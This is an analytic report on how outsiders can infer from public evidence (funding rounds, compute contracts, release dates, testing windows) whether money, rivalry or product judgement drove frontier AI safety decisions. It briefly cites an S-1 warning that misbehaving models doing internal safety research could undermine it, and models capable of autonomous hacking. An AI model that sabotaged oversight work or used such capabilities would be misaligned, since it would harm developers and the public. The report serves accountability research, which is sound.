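# Inferring Financial Pressure on AI Safety Decisions from Public Evidence

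## How AI developers are funded and what counts as a safety decision

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Their work costs many billions of dollars a year. They also decide how long to test a model, what protections to put around it and when to release it, and those decisions affect how much harm the model might do.

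When an AI company tests a model only briefly or drops a promise, outsiders often suspect that it needed the money. They can rarely check, because the company decides in private and the public sees only indirect evidence, such as release dates, safety reports, resignations, leaked memos, and securities filings. Interpreting that evidence requires some understanding of how these companies are funded, what they owe, and where in a model's development a need for money could affect decisions.

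### Sources of funding

OpenAI and Anthropic funded their growth through equity rounds, in which investors buy new shares at a price that implies a value for the whole company. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip designer NVIDIA and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. These investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their investment.

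Amazon and NVIDIA are also OpenAI's suppliers, and the same announcement covered a partnership with Amazon and new computing capacity from NVIDIA. It is common for suppliers to invest in AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent their data centres to AI developers and hold shares in some of them, so part of an investment can return to the investor as rent.

AI developers also make money from sales. Individuals pay for subscriptions, while businesses mostly pay by use, at a price per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 80% of it from business customers on usage fees.

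Google, Meta and Microsoft can fund AI with profits from older businesses such as advertising and software. But even a rich parent company may want outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

The newest source of funding is the stock market. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic passed that record in November with $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, but existing shareholders sold about 24 million of them, leaving the company roughly $79.4 billion before fees. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

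### Computing contracts as fixed obligations

Much of this money goes on computing power, which developers reserve years ahead because data centres take a long time to build and late buyers pay more. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multi-year deals, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports these figures from an amendment to the company's S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

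The cheaper long contracts commit developers to future payments. Anthropic's commitments came to about $895.4 billion in that amendment, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure over roughly two decades. Deutscher cites a July report that puts OpenAI's commitments at more than $665 billion. Kahn explains that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver and had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. The company told investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

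A made-up case shows why this could matter for safety. Suppose a developer pays $3 billion a month for reserved machines and expects a new model to add $1 billion a month in sales. Six more weeks of testing cost it $1.5 billion in sales and save it nothing in rent. If it rented by the hour, a slower launch would at least shrink the bill. (It can put the waiting machines to other work, such as research, which softens the loss.)

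Contracts that spread a huge total over twenty years put less immediate pressure on a developer than a bill due this week. Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. The contracts still give a developer a lasting reason to want growth, but that doesn't establish whether this reason ever decided a particular safety question.

### From training to the published report

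A safety decision is a choice about testing, safeguards, release, safety staffing or published commitments that affects the risk a model poses. Developers make many of these choices with reference to a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies, including all six named above, had a framework by December 2025. It found that nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

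Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a convenient model to follow from start to finish.

Safety decisions start with training. A company must divide its chips between safety researchers, who need them for experiments, and the teams that train the next model or serve paying customers. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026 and had to decide how to allocate it. A company can also decide whether a training run should continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

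Staff usually work with a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sealed-off environments and public release, and assigns alignment testing (checking whether a model behaves as its developers intend) to that stage. Customers never see some of the risks involved. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned in its S-1 that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misbehaving models could undermine that work. A company has to decide how many people to employ to watch for this, and safety staff bring in little revenue directly.

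Pre-deployment testing is the safety evaluation of a model before release, by the developer or by outsiders. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. METR's outside tests were consistent with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. On alignment, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

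More testing can nearly always narrow that kind of uncertainty, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Each extra week takes staff time and delays sales, and the results can create further expense. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its framework, the first of its models to do so. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the finding obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. A developer under financial strain therefore has a reason to want a borderline result to fall below the threshold, though OpenAI placed Astra above it.

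Safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones. A strict classifier also blocks some harmless requests, which paying users dislike. For this reason, Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to vetted organisations. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that some legitimate work would be blocked. It had made a similar choice in June. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they came into play in under 5% of sessions on average. By its own account, Anthropic kept the protection strong and accepted annoying some users in order to release sooner,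 so a wish to ship early doesn't always weaken safeguards.

Management then picks a release date. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, dated the Fable 5.1 system card 1 September and announced the next version on 9 November, gaps of 84 and 69 days. Testing has to fit into those gaps or overlap with work on the next model. Prices also fell, from $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5 at launch to $8 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

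The last group of safety decisions concerns documents. A system card, which some firms call a model card, is the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. A thorough card takes work, and its contents can embarrass the company. Developers also need to revise their safety frameworks regularly, and the verbs they choose affect how firmly they commit to act. In the excerpts that METR collected, Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk, whereas xAI described procedures that it "may utilize". California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This gives any company a reason to prefer looser verbs, and a company short of money has more reason than most.

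### Financial pressure and its four forms

Suppose a developer tests a model for two weeks after testing its predecessor for six. Financial pressure explains the cut if a need for cash, revenue or investor confidence was strong enough to change the developer's decision. Every company wants more money, so that desire alone is not enough to explain the cut.

Competitive racing means acting sooner or less carefully because a rival is about to act, regardless of the firm's own cash position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds this sort of attitude in the company's filing. He interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together, a view that a firm could hold whatever its finances.

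Product reasoning is ordinary judgement about what users need, what is ready and which tests are worth running. For example, a new model may differ so little from the old one that two weeks of testing is enough.

Financial pressure takes several forms, which act over different timescales. The simplest is a cash shortage, when bills fall due before the money to pay them arrives. A company in that position might lay off staff who bring in no revenue, or launch a product early to start charging for it. Anthropic was far from a cash shortage in September 2026, when it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

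A company with plenty of cash can still miss a revenue target. OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion of run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year). According to a Wall Street Journal source quoted in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), that was the same as two months before and about 20% less than OpenAI had hoped for. OpenAI responded that its advertising business was growing fast and that cybersecurity offered new sales. Managers who are behind on a revenue target have a reason to launch a product earlier or loosen a filter that customers complain about. The article doesn't indicate that OpenAI did either.

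A company raising a funding round has to convince investors before they commit, which puts it under time pressure. OpenAI had reportedly collected $11 billion by 6 November 2026 and could add up to $9 billion in the following weeks. Landymore cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI struggled to fill the round even after lowering its goal. An impressive model helps a company attract investors and a safety scandal would hurt, so the same pressure can make the company hurry or make it careful.

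A listed company's share price is public every trading day. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reported that one investment bank had set a target of $150 before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and that employees could sell 10% of their holdings that day. Ordinary shareholders cannot simply vote in a less cautious board, because the founders control 50.1% of the general vote and an independent trust chooses most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company is also a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance shareholders' returns against other interests. But a falling share price would still make employees poorer and make it more expensive to raise capital, and Axios suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of that legal status.

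### Who needs the answer

How regulators should respond when a company limits its safety testing depends partly on why it did so. If the cause is competition, a rule has to bind every competitor, since a firm that slows down alone loses ground. If the cause is the company's own finances, closer supervision of that company may be enough. And if the company correctly judged that more testing would add nothing, there may be nothing to fix.

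Investors carry some of the risk. Anthropic told them in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Customers use these models in their own systems and have to judge how far to trust a system card. Employees have to decide whether to stay, often while holding shares whose value depends on the launches they worry about.

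Companies give reasons for their decisions, but a company accused of trading safety for money has an interest in offering some other explanation. It may not know the real reason itself, because many people are involved in a release, and the finance chief and the head of research can support the same date for different reasons. Companies also adjust what they say to their audience. The commentator Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its filing, so as to sound like a normal business. If his interpretation is right, a reader who relied on the filing alone would underestimate how much safety motivates Anthropic.

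Outside inspection helps with part of the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing assessors from METR and three other organisations inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest, employee interviews and publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subjects of assessment, but not management's reasons for choosing a launch date.

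## Why money, rivalry and product judgement are hard to tell apart

If financial pressure made a developer cut its testing, then the same developer, with the same rivals and the same model but much more money, would have tested for longer. Nobody can observe that situation because it never happened. Outsiders have to infer what the developer would have done, and several other explanations usually fit what they can see.

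### Motives as counterfactuals

The claim that a richer developer would have decided differently is a counterfactual, a statement of how things would have gone if some fact had been different. Claims about the other two motives are also counterfactuals. Competitive racing mattered if the developer would have decided differently without a rival close by. Product reasoning mattered if the developer would have decided differently had users not wanted the product, or had the extra tests looked worth running.

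Each of these questions changes one fact and leaves the rest alone, which is hard to imagine when the facts are linked. Users who want a product also pay for it, so removing their demand would also reduce revenue. A more precise version of the product question keeps the sales forecast fixed and changes only the developer's opinion of the tests.

A claim that a firm is rich should also rest on a figure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay: which computing bills would continue, what the firm would owe its customers, and what would happen to cash, forecasts and pay. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, offers the 90 days as a stress test, not a norm. If a firm could comfortably afford a three-month delay but still dropped four weeks of testing, lack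 of cash probably wasn't the reason, though the firm may have been protecting a revenue target.

Counterfactual reasoning also gives odd results when a decision has several sufficient causes. Suppose a developer faces both a funding round and a rival's launch, and either alone would have led it to cut its testing. Removing just one would not have prevented the cut, so neither pressure seems to have made a difference, yet the developer would have kept testing if both had been absent. In other cases, neither pressure is strong enough alone but the two together lead to the cut, so removing either would have prevented it. The question of whether money or rivalry caused the cut may therefore have no single answer, and it helps to ask what would have happened without both.

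### Why the motives overlap

A developer that loses ground to rivals also loses revenue, so rivalry and financial pressure are hard to tell apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Anthropic's prospectus also links the two, warning that safety measures may slow the company's progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

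Fundraising also depends on being near the front. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that many AI developers are startups with huge losses. If they fall behind or miss the growth they promised, investors may abandon them, and the likely result is closure or a forced sale to more aggressive owners. He concludes that the fear of going under compounds the effect of competition and pushes firms to take even less care over rare disasters. (Trout works for a company that insures AI and he favours compulsory insurance, so he has some stake in finding that the market fails.)

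These motives overlap only partly. Trout also observes that the heads of these companies appear to believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future. Someone who believes that would hurry however much money the company had. Anthropic's filing shows how hard it can be to separate this motive from ordinary business. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company expects its business to lose to rivals unless it gets AI to do much of the work of improving AI. An executive could pursue that goal out of fear for the company's income, fear of a particular rival, or both.

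Product judgement is also hard to separate from money and rivalry. Customers dislike models that invent facts, so a developer that reduces such errors makes its model both safer and easier to sell. Trout expects competition to lead developers to fund this kind of safety work and neglect work on rare catastrophes, which gives them no dependable advantage over rivals. A developer that moves staff from catastrophic risks to everyday reliability might therefore be seeking revenue, keeping up with a competitor, or acting on a sincere view of where most of the harm lies.

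Safety decisions can also have causes other than money, rivalry and product judgement. A research chief may honestly change their mind about a test and drop it after it finds nothing in five successive models, as they would have done at any company. A new law can force a developer to rewrite its safety policy by a fixed date, which may happen to fall in the same month as a funding round. Governments also apply pressure directly. In a dispute that Nolan describes, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Political pressure of this kind also becomes financial if customers then stay away.

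### What each motive predicts

Although the motives overlap, they should leave somewhat different traces. The table gives the pattern to expect if one motive acted alone.

| Motive | Timing of the cut | Which work the firm cuts | What happens after money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial pressure | Before a funding round, a share offering, a large bill or the end of a quarter, whatever rivals are doing | Expensive work that brings in no revenue soon, including research far from any launch | The firm restores the work or lengthens testing |
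| Competitive racing | Just before or after a rival's launch, especially if the firm is behind | Anything that delays the launch, even if it is cheap | Nothing changes while the rival is close; the firm may speed up, since money buys more computing power |
| Product reasoning | When the model is ready, with no link to rounds or rivals | Tests that found little before, or that suit an older kind of model | Nothing changes until the tests or the users turn up problems |

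The middle column is probably the most useful, because a shortage of cash and a shortage of time threaten different safety measures. A four-person team that studies risks from models ten years away costs money but doesn't delay launches. A two-week waiting period before launch adds little to the wage bill, but it holds up the release by two weeks. A firm that drops the team and keeps the waiting period therefore looks short of money, while one that keeps the team and drops the waiting period looks short of time.

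The last column works well for a cash shortage but badly for other kinds of financial pressure. Investors who have just paid a high price for shares expect matching growth, so a funding round that ends a cash shortage can create pressure to grow. If a company raises billions and still doesn't restore its old testing, a cash shortage is a less likely explanation, but a revenue target remains possible.

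A laboratory game gives some support to the row on racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round.

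Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held up. In further analysis of the data from 338 participants, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this pattern was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Because the researchers found these patterns after their planned tests failed, the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them heavily. The moves that put players ahead also earned them more money, so the game mixed money with rivalry, much as the real industry does.

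### Likelihood ratios and a worked case

Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than the other. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable it is. If a certain email would turn up in 50% of cases of rivalry and 10% of cases of financial pressure, the ratio is 5 to 1 in favour of rivalry. If an executive urges staff to move fast, the ratio is close to 1, because executives do that whatever their motive.

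The ratio doesn't give the answer by itself, because it also matters how plausible each explanation was to begin with. That starting probability is the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two:

new probability of an explanation = (prior × probability of the evidence under that explanation) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the explanations)

A hypothetical developer cuts its testing from six weeks to two, shortly before both a funding round and a rival's launch. An outsider initially assigns a probability of 0.30 to money, 0.40 to rivalry and 0.30 to product judgement.

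The outsider then needs to know how likely the timing is under each explanation. Suppose the weeks just before a funding round make up a quarter of this developer's calendar, the weeks just before a rival's launch make up a fifth, and the two fall independently. If money drove the cut, it was certain to come just before a round and had a 0.20 chance of also coming just before a launch. If rivalry drove it, it was certain to come just before a launch and had a 0.25 chance of also coming just before a round. If product judgement alone drove it, the timing was unrelated to either event, so the chance of it coming just before both was 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05.

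Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.060 for money, 0.100 for rivalry and 0.015 for product judgement. Dividing each by their total, 0.175, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.34, 0.57 and 0.09. The timing makes product judgement unlikely, but it barely helps distinguish money from rivalry, because the likelihood ratio between those two is only 1.25.

Now somebody leaks a memo in which an executive names the rival's launch as a reason to hurry. The outsider puts the probability of such a memo becoming public at 0.50 if rivalry was the cause and 0.10 under either other explanation. The same calculation updates the probabilities to about 0.10 for money, 0.87 for rivalry and 0.03 for product judgement.

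Other inputs give other answers. In the table, each of the last four rows changes one thing and keeps the rest of the case as it was. (Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

| State of the evidence | Money | Rivalry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After the timing | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| After the timing and the memo | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Both, with priors of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
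| Both, in a crowded calendar: half the year falls just before a round and 60% just before a launch | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Both, at a firm where staff always talk about rivals (memo likelihoods of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30) | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Both, but the executive names the funding round instead (memo likelihoods of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10) | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Even an outsider who strongly suspected a financial motive at first would favour rivalry as the explanation after reading the memo. But how much the memo counts as evidence depends on how unusual it is. If people at the firm mention competitors in half their messages, one more mention is weak evidence, and the probability of a financial motive is still about a third.

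The choice of explanations affects the result even more than the numbers do. The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three is true. A fourth possibility is that the developer cut its testing only because both pressures arrived together. Suppose this joint explanation has a prior of 0.10, with money alone at 0.25, rivalry alone at 0.35 and product judgement at 0.30. The double coincidence is certain under the joint explanation. If the memo is as likely under it as under rivalry alone, the joint explanation's probability rises to 0.50, while rivalry alone gets 0.44 and money alone 0.05. The chance that money played a necessary part is then about 0.55, compared with 0.10 in the three-way calculation from the same evidence.

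Nobody can measure most of these inputs. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, concede that analysts of single cases can never specify the probabilities unambiguously. They still think the numbers can train people's intuition and show exactly where two analysts disagree. Two critics may disagree about whether the memo is damning or just office chatter, and it is better for them to argue about that than about whether the company is greedy. Other scholars doubt that the exercise is worth the trouble, and *Understanding Bayesianism* defends it against their objections. For an outsider studying AI companies, a figure such as 0.87 is best understood as "probably rivalry, if these assumptions are about right".

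Several weak clues can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Three such clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 8. Three newspaper reports that all quote the same former employee count as one clue.

### Process tracing

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single event. One of their methods is process tracing, in which they look within the case for evidence of the steps from cause to outcome. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead with a shattered skull.

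A hoop test rules out any explanation that fails it. Straker could not have struck such a blow to his own head, which rules out suicide. One obvious hoop test for financial pressure is whether the people who shortened the tests knew at the time that the company needed money. If they fixed the two-week schedule in March and the shortfall appeared in May, financial pressure is ruled out. Passing this test proves little, because nearly every executive knows that the company would like more money.

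Smoking-gun evidence nearly proves an explanation, but its absence doesn't refute it. In the story, someone drugged the stable boy's curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have done so, so the plot began in that household. An equivalent for an AI company would be minutes of a meeting in which the finance chief says that the funding round will collapse unless the model ships by 1 June, and the head of safety agrees to drop four weeks of tests for that reason.

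Most clues are weaker than either, and Collier calls these straws in the wind. The dog's silence on the night of the theft suggests that it knew the intruder, but it could have been quiet for other reasons. A launch date close to a funding round is also a straw in the wind.

Evidence is doubly decisive when it confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. A single piece of evidence rarely does both in social science, so investigators usually combine tests. In "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes rules out two human suspects, leaving the horse, which had kicked Straker. Elimination only works if the true explanation is among those considered. An outsider who considers money and rivalry but not an honest change of mind can rule out one and wrongly accept the other.

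Collier also describes a test that suits outsiders well. A real cause often has side effects besides the outcome being explained. Straker had practised his plan to injure the horse on some sheep, and the lame sheep supported Holmes's theory. If a shortage of cash made a developer cut its testing, the shortage should also show up elsewhere at about the same time, in a hiring freeze, late payments to suppliers or cancelled projects unrelated to safety. If the company was hiring freely and leasing new offices that month, a cash shortage looks doubtful.

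The strength of a test depends on background knowledge. The surgical knife Straker was carrying is a smoking gun if trainers never own such knives, and a straw in the wind if some do. The same is true of the leaked memo, which falls well short of proof with a likelihood ratio of 5. In a 2019 addendum, Collier says his original scheme treated explanations as mutually exclusive, and he cites later work by Sherry Zaks on explanations that can be true together. That correction is important for AI companies because evidence for rivalry doesn't always count against money as an explanation.

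An investigator with full access to the company's files learns much more from finding no memo about the rival than an outsider does from seeing no leak. In the worked case, the investigator's finding would shift the probabilities reached after the timing evidence to about 0.46 for money, 0.43 for rivalry and 0.11 for product judgement, putting money narrowly in front. For the outsider, if only one such memo in ten ever leaks, the probabilities hardly move, to about 0.35, 0.56 and 0.09.

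Companies could create better evidence in advance. Sharma proposes that whenever someone overrides a safety pause, the company should record who did it and why before the release goes ahead. Anthropic already has a rule that might produce a similar record. According to Sharma, both the board and the company's independent trust must explicitly approve the risk report when the company's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. A record of that approval would show that rivals' conduct was part of the formal reasoning, though not that it decided the outcome, and the public might never see it.

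### Comparing changes across firms

Process tracing examines a single case. Economists more often compare groups, and difference-in-differences is the method that best fits this problem. It compares the change in a group affected by a shock with the change in a similar group that was not affected. The classic example, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) uses to explain the method, is David Card and Alan Krueger's study of fast-food jobs. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared employment in the two states in February and November of that year, and used the change in Pennsylvania to estimate how employment in New Jersey would have changed without the rise.

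Suppose that credit becomes expensive, and average testing time at a cash-poor AI developer that depends on loans falls from six weeks to three. Over the same period, testing time at a cash-rich developer falls from six weeks to five. The estimated effect of the credit shock is (3 − 6) − (5 − 6), or minus two weeks. The poorer firm would presumably have cut the other week anyway, perhaps because the whole industry was in a hurry.

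Everything depends on the word "presumably". The method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the shock both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines this as

E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | A] = E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0)]

Here Y₀ and Y₁ are the outcomes before and after the shock, the zero in brackets marks the outcome without the shock, A is the firm's group, and E means the average. The average change without the shock must not depend on the group. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody sees the shocked group without its shock. This assumption could easily fail for AI developers. If the poorer firm is also further behind, and firms that are behind respond more strongly to rivals, then a burst of competition would shorten its testing more than the richer firm's. The calculation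 would then count that extra cut as an effect of money.

The method also requires that firms don't react before the shock arrives. Managers usually see a funding round coming months ahead. If they cut tests early, the "before" figure for testing is too low and the comparison understates the effect.

Firms also choose when to raise money, and may do so when a strong model is nearly ready. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which ways of choosing are compatible with parallel trends and offer a method for breaking the bias from the others into components. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends plotting the outcome over time around the event, checking whether a test of earlier trends could have detected a problem, and reporting how well the conclusion holds if the trends weren't quite parallel. AI developers make few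 major releases a year, so the trends to plot are short. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, warn that standard statistical tests may also be unreliable when a shock hits only one or a few units.

A natural experiment avoids the problem of choice because it relies on an event outside the firm's control that changes one pressure and leaves the others alone. For example, a court might unexpectedly block a rival's launch a week before a developer's own. If the developer promptly restores the four weeks of tests it had cut, rivalry was probably the reason for cutting them. If it still launches on the original date, either something else was driving the schedule or it was too late to change plans. Even this example doesn't fully isolate rivalry, since investors may find the developer more attractive once its rival is in trouble, which would ease its money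 problems at the same time.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Outsiders usually investigate after something has gone wrong, so they know things the managers did not know when they made the decision. If a model causes harm, two weeks of testing looks reckless. But the managers may have faced a 2% chance of that harm, and they would have made the same decision in the 49 cases out of 50 in which nothing happened. Outsiders can therefore infer very little about the managers' motives from how bad the result was.

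Hindsight also distorts the timing. If a rival launched nine days after a developer cut its tests, the developer could only have been responding to the launch if it knew or suspected that the launch was coming. A funding round that closed in June may have looked certain in April, or it may not have existed yet. The relevant dates are those on which managers learned of such events or began to expect them, and these are much harder to find than the dates of public announcements.

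People also tend to collect only the cases that fit. Suppose a developer made 30 releases, 12 of them in the weeks before a funding round, and shortened the testing for four of those 12. A critic can list four rushed launches, each just before a funding round, and the list will look damning. But if the developer also shortened the testing for six of the other 18 releases, the rate of shortened testing is one in three in both groups, so the four cases are no evidence that funding rounds lead to shorter tests. To find this out, the critic would also have to count the eight fully tested releases that came before a round and the 18 that didn't come before one.

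Those missing cases are hard to find because they don't make news. Employees rarely leak that testing went on as planned. Companies do sometimes publicise their own restraint, as Anthropic did with the month-long training delay that EconoTimes reports, but a collection drawn from corporate announcements would be biased in the opposite direction.

A flexible definition causes a similar problem. If an investigator may count a funding round two weeks after a launch, three months after, or shortly before, almost any launch will have a funding round near it. It is safer to list every release in a period, decide what counts as shortened testing and how many days count as "just before", and only then look up the dates of funding rounds and rivals' launches.

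## Release dates set against funding rounds, rival launches and share offerings

Companies announce their release dates, so these are the easiest evidence for outsiders to collect. A critic may notice that a launch came a week before a funding round, or two days after a rival's launch. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such timing would happen by chance.

### The chance of a coincidence

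Suppose rivals launch models at an average rate of r per day, at random and independently of one another. The chance that no launch falls within a window of w days is exp(−rw), so

chance of at least one launch in the window = 1 − exp(−rw)

A rival that releases models at random times, on average once every 30 days, has a 39% chance of releasing one in any given 15-day window. With three such rivals, the chance of at least one release is 78%.

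Actual release rates depend heavily on which releases count. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted only flagship models and major new versions. It put the yearly rate in mid-2026 at six for Anthropic, five for OpenAI, four for Google, two for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and zero for Meta. Evertune's fuller list, which includes cheaper models, shows that Anthropic, Google or Meta launched a language model on nine days between 1 July and 30 September 2026. The table applies the formula to both counts, from OpenAI's point of view.

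| Rival launches counted | Launches per day | Chance in 15 days | Chance in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One imaginary rival, one launch every 30 days | 0.033 | 39% | 63% |
| Three such rivals | 0.100 | 78% | 95% |
| Flagships only (Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Meta) | 0.033 | 39% | 63% |
| All language models (Anthropic, Google, Meta) | 0.098 | 77% | 95% |

Launches aren't truly random, but the formula is accurate enough here. Of the 78 possible 15-day windows in those three months, 63 (81%) contained a rival launch.

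Even if racing always produced a rival launch within 15 days, finding one would favour racing over an unrelated cause by only 1.3 to 1 on the fuller count and 2.6 to 1 on the flagship count. Counting 15 days on either side of a launch creates a 30-day window, in which an investigator will nearly always find another launch.

Narrow windows are more informative. On the fuller count, the chance of a rival launch on a given day is about 9%, or 13% if companies launch only on weekdays. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 February 2026 and again on 22 September. Those matches suggest that one company was watching the other. They don't show that either cut its testing, because a company can finish a model and hold it back until a rival launches.

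Launches can also fall close to funding events by chance. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering on 1 June 2026, days after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. It launched Fable 5 eight days after filing. Evertune lists ten new Anthropic models between April and October, so any 15-day window in that period had about an even chance of containing one. Anthropic was also preparing for a financial event for much of the year, with a funding round in May, the filing in June and the listing in November.

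### How long outside testers had

A launch date doesn't show how a company used the preceding weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (Michael Chen, 2026) compiles what companies and evaluators have published about how long outside testers had with each model. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to check the original sources.

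The testers include METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the independent evaluators Apollo Research and SecureBio. The table lists most of Chen's entries.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various | About 2.5 months (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
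| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (METR wrote "three weeks") |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
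| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

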